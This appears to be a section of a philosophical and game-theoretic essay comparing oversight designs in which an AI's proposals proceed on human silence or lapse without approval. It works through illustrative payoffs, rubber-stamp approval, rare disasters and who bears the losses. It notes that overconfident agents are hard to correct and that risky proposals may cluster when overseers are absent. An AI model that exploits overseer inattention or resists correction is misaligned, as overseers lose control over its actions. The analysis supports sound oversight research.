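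The human in the off-switch game always makes a choice, so the game doesn't address silence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe her as pressing the off switch or leaving it alone, while Neth describes her as approving or rejecting a proposal, and the results are the same. The two designs give different results only if she may not be paying attention.

### What an unread proposal is worth

To apply the game to overseers, let *U* be how much better things go if the action happens than if it doesn't. *U* already includes the harm from waiting, since a plan that prevents a loss has a positive value. Let *M* be the average of max(*U*, 0), which counts bad actions as zero. This is the proposals' average value if someone reviews all of them and always decides correctly. Let E[*U*] be their average value if all of them go ahead, and let *q* be the chance that the overseer actually reviews a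 proposal.

Suppose a human reviews a share *q* of an AI's proposals, and a reviewed proposal is worth *M* on average. Under opt-in, unreviewed actions don't go ahead, so the average value per proposal is *qM*. Under default-proceed, they do, so it is *qM* + (1 − *q*)E[*U*], where E[*U*] is the average value of an unreviewed action. If *q* is the same under both designs, the difference is (1 − *q*)E[*U*]. The AI should therefore treat silence as permission only if an unreviewed action does more good than harm on average.

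Suppose that 80% of proposals are worth 10 and the other 20% are worth −30. (All figures in this section are illustrative.) Then *M* is 8 and E[*U*] is 2.

| Design | Really reviewed | The other proposals | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default-proceed | 30% | all go ahead | 3.8 |
| Opt-in, same attention | 30% | all lapse | 2.4 |
| Opt-in, more attention | 80% | all lapse | 6.4 |
| Opt-in, some approved unread | 30% | 60% approved unread, 10% lapse | 3.6 |

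If overseers review the same share of proposals under both rules, default-proceed does better, because the average unread proposal is worth 2 and opt-in discards it. Opt-in does better if having to answer raises the share they review from 30% to more than 47.5%, and much better if it raises it to 80%. But Anthropic's data suggest that manual review can become habitual, so requiring an answer may not increase attention that much.

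The last row describes an overseer who approves most requests without reading them. If she approved every request she didn't read, the two designs would be worth the same.

Overseers who review a proposal can still get it wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allowed for one simple kind of mistake in the original game, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of mistakes. If Ana decides correctly on 90% of the good proposals she reviews and 90% of the bad ones, a review is worth 6.6 on average instead of 8. With 30% reviewed, default-proceed is then worth about 3.4 and opt-in about 2.0. The gap is still 1.4, so the quality of her reviews doesn't affect which default is better, as long as it is the same under both.

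If the overseer's judgement is poor enough, asking her makes things worse. An overseer who answered at random would reduce the average value of a proposal from 2 to 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that if a self-driving car were taking a toddler to preschool alone, it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

### Asking only about the dangerous ones

An overseer may also lack information that the AI has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. The computer's version and the code's version are each equally likely to be 1.0 or 2.0.

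| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, without saying which code it has, the user should say yes only if she has version 2.0, and the average result is 1. If it runs the code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about the code for 2.0, the average rises to 1.75. Because it doesn't ask about the code that can do little damage, she knows when it does ask that the code could crash her computer. If the assistant told her every time which code it had, she could always choose correctly and the average would be 2. But Garber and colleagues assume that answering takes her no effort. If it takes some, asking only about the dangerous code may still be better.

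Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend similar sorting. Their system classifies actions by how much damage they could do and whether the damage is reversible. It then blocks some outright, lets low-risk ones run and sends the rest to a human.

Reversibility makes a large difference to the calculation. If someone can undo most of the damage from a bad action, reducing the loss from 30 to 3, E[*U*] rises from 2 to 7.4. Default-proceed with only 30% of proposals reviewed is then worth about 7.6, which is more than opt-in with 80% reviewed. This supports Yan's suggestion of a short countdown for reversible actions. The argument barely applies to the pump, because nobody can get the water out of the neighbour's machines before it ruins them.

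### One disaster in a thousand

Actions can go well nearly every time and still be bad on average. Suppose that 999 proposals in 1,000 are worth 1 and the other is worth −2,000. The average value, E[*U*], is then about −1. If the overseer reviews 30% of proposals and catches every bad one among them, default-proceed, where silence lets an action go ahead, is worth about −0.4 per proposal. Opt-in, where an action needs approval, is worth about 0.3. But if the overseer also approves another 60% of all proposals unread, opt-in falls to about −0.3 and loses most of its advantage over default-proceed.

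The company's records might give no warning of this, because there is a 61% chance that 500 such proposals would all go well. If the disaster happened once in 4,000 proposals instead of once in 1,000, E[*U*] would be about 0.5 and the AI should go ahead on silence. Somebody therefore has to estimate the risk of an event that may never have happened at that company. The estimate will often come from the system's maker or buyer, and both have reasons to want the system to run without interruptions.

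Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent that is overconfident about the value of its actions will be difficult to correct. This is a reason to distrust rules under which an agent asks only when it is unsure, like the one Cognition announced for Devin. *A2H* also makes an agent ask when its confidence falls below a threshold, but requires approval for irreversible actions however confident the agent is.

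Whether an AI's proposals should go ahead on silence depends partly on how good the unreviewed proposals are on average, and these may be worse than the rest. If an AI that controls pumps makes its riskiest proposals during storms at night, when the duty engineer is busy or asleep, a good record on quiet afternoons is weak evidence that those proposals are safe.

### Who pays for the average

The calculation adds up gains and losses but ignores who gets them. In the first example, suppose the company gains 10 from each good plan and the neighbour loses 30 from each bad one. Under default-proceed with 30% of plans reviewed, the company gains an average of 8 per plan and the neighbour loses 4.2. Under opt-in with the same share reviewed, the company gains 2.4 and the neighbour loses nothing. The total is higher under default-proceed, but the neighbour bears all the losses. The company could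 compensate him and still gain more than under opt-in, which might be acceptable for a few ruined tools but not if someone could drown.

Even if he were compensated, the workshop's owner might object that the workshop is his. On Woollard's view, the doctrine protects people against interference with what belongs to them, and that protection would be worth little if a company could flood his workshop whenever the average gain was large enough. Opt-in doesn't guarantee that anyone will respect his rights, because Ana can approve a flood as easily as she can let one happen, but it gives him some protection when nobody is reviewing the proposal. The company could also ask him, but it shouldn't treat his silence as permission, since he never took a job that involves watching for its messages.

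The calculation also gives a loan refusal the same value whether Marta made it after reading the file or the bank's AI made it while she was on holiday. Tom may care about the difference, and data protection law distinguishes between the two.

Because of these gaps, a positive average isn't enough to justify going ahead on silence. Whoever could lose from the action should also have accepted the arrangement, or be easy to compensate. A programmer who lets Devin change her own code after thirty seconds of silence meets this condition, because a bad plan mostly wastes her own time. Ana's company doesn't meet it when it pumps water towards the workshop, but its system could run the pumps within its own site on silence and wait for approval before sending water anywhere else.

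### Whoever chose the setting

Somebody has to choose the default, and no default is neutral. The maker chooses the initial setting, and so decides for every customer who never opens the settings. An employer who could change the default but leaves it alone is omitting to act, but he can hardly disclaim responsibility for it.

Suppose Ana's manager switches the system to default-proceed, and in B3 the pump floods the workshop while she is asleep. Did the manager flood it or only allow it to flood? If a farmer sets a timer to open a sluice every night and goes on holiday, and the water ruins the field next door, he flooded the field even though he was away. The manager also arranged for something to happen without him, but he didn't know what the plans would be. If the manual told him that the system sometimes moves water onto neighbouring land, and he let unanswered plans run anyway, it is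 hard to see how he merely allowed the flood. If nobody could have expected such a plan, he is more like someone who lights a bushfire that kills a person days later. He helped cause the flood, but it would be odd to say he flooded the workshop.

He might say that Ana could have stopped it. That doesn't help him in B3, because she made no choice that came between his decision and the flood. It helps him a little in B1, where she read the plan and wanted it to go ahead. Even then, his instruction started the pump, and she only declined to cancel it.

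A manager who chooses opt-in can also contribute to a harm. Suppose the river is rising towards the workshop, the AI offers to shut the floodgate, and the offer lapses because Ana is asleep. The manager contributed to the flood by making the company's help depend on her answer. On Foot's account he seems only to have allowed the flood, since the river was coming anyway. So if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, he has a reason to choose opt-in for plans that could harm outsiders, even when letting them go ahead on silence has slightly better outcomes on average. A consequentialist would reply that the average outcomes already include everything that matters, and would worry as much about harm from a lapsed offer as about equal harm from a plan that went ahead.

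The manager's responsibility normally adds to Ana's rather than replacing it. If she reads the plan, has time to stop it and stays silent without a good reason, his choice of a bad default doesn't make her any less to blame. In one way his choice adds to her duties, because leaving a message unread is more dangerous when silence lets the AI go ahead. But he can fairly expect her to read the messages only if he gives her time. If he doesn't, she may not be to blame at all, and he has to answer for the flood of messages.

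Employers control much of what determines whether oversight works. Overman and Bayati treat their model's safety conditions as specifications that a designer has to meet by setting the penalties on the agent for asking and on the human for monitoring it. For real workplaces, Mitchell and colleagues want employers to give overseers breaks, rotate them between tasks, and make sure that whoever reviews a proposal doesn't benefit from it. Ana would have difficulty meeting the last requirement if her bonus depended on the stores.

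Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors among an agent's outputs to see whether overseers catch them. This would give a company a rough idea of how many bad proposals its overseers miss, though the researchers admit that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results. If a company plants twenty bad proposals, finds that its engineers missed fifteen and still lets unanswered plans run, it can't blame the next flood on an engineer's oversight.
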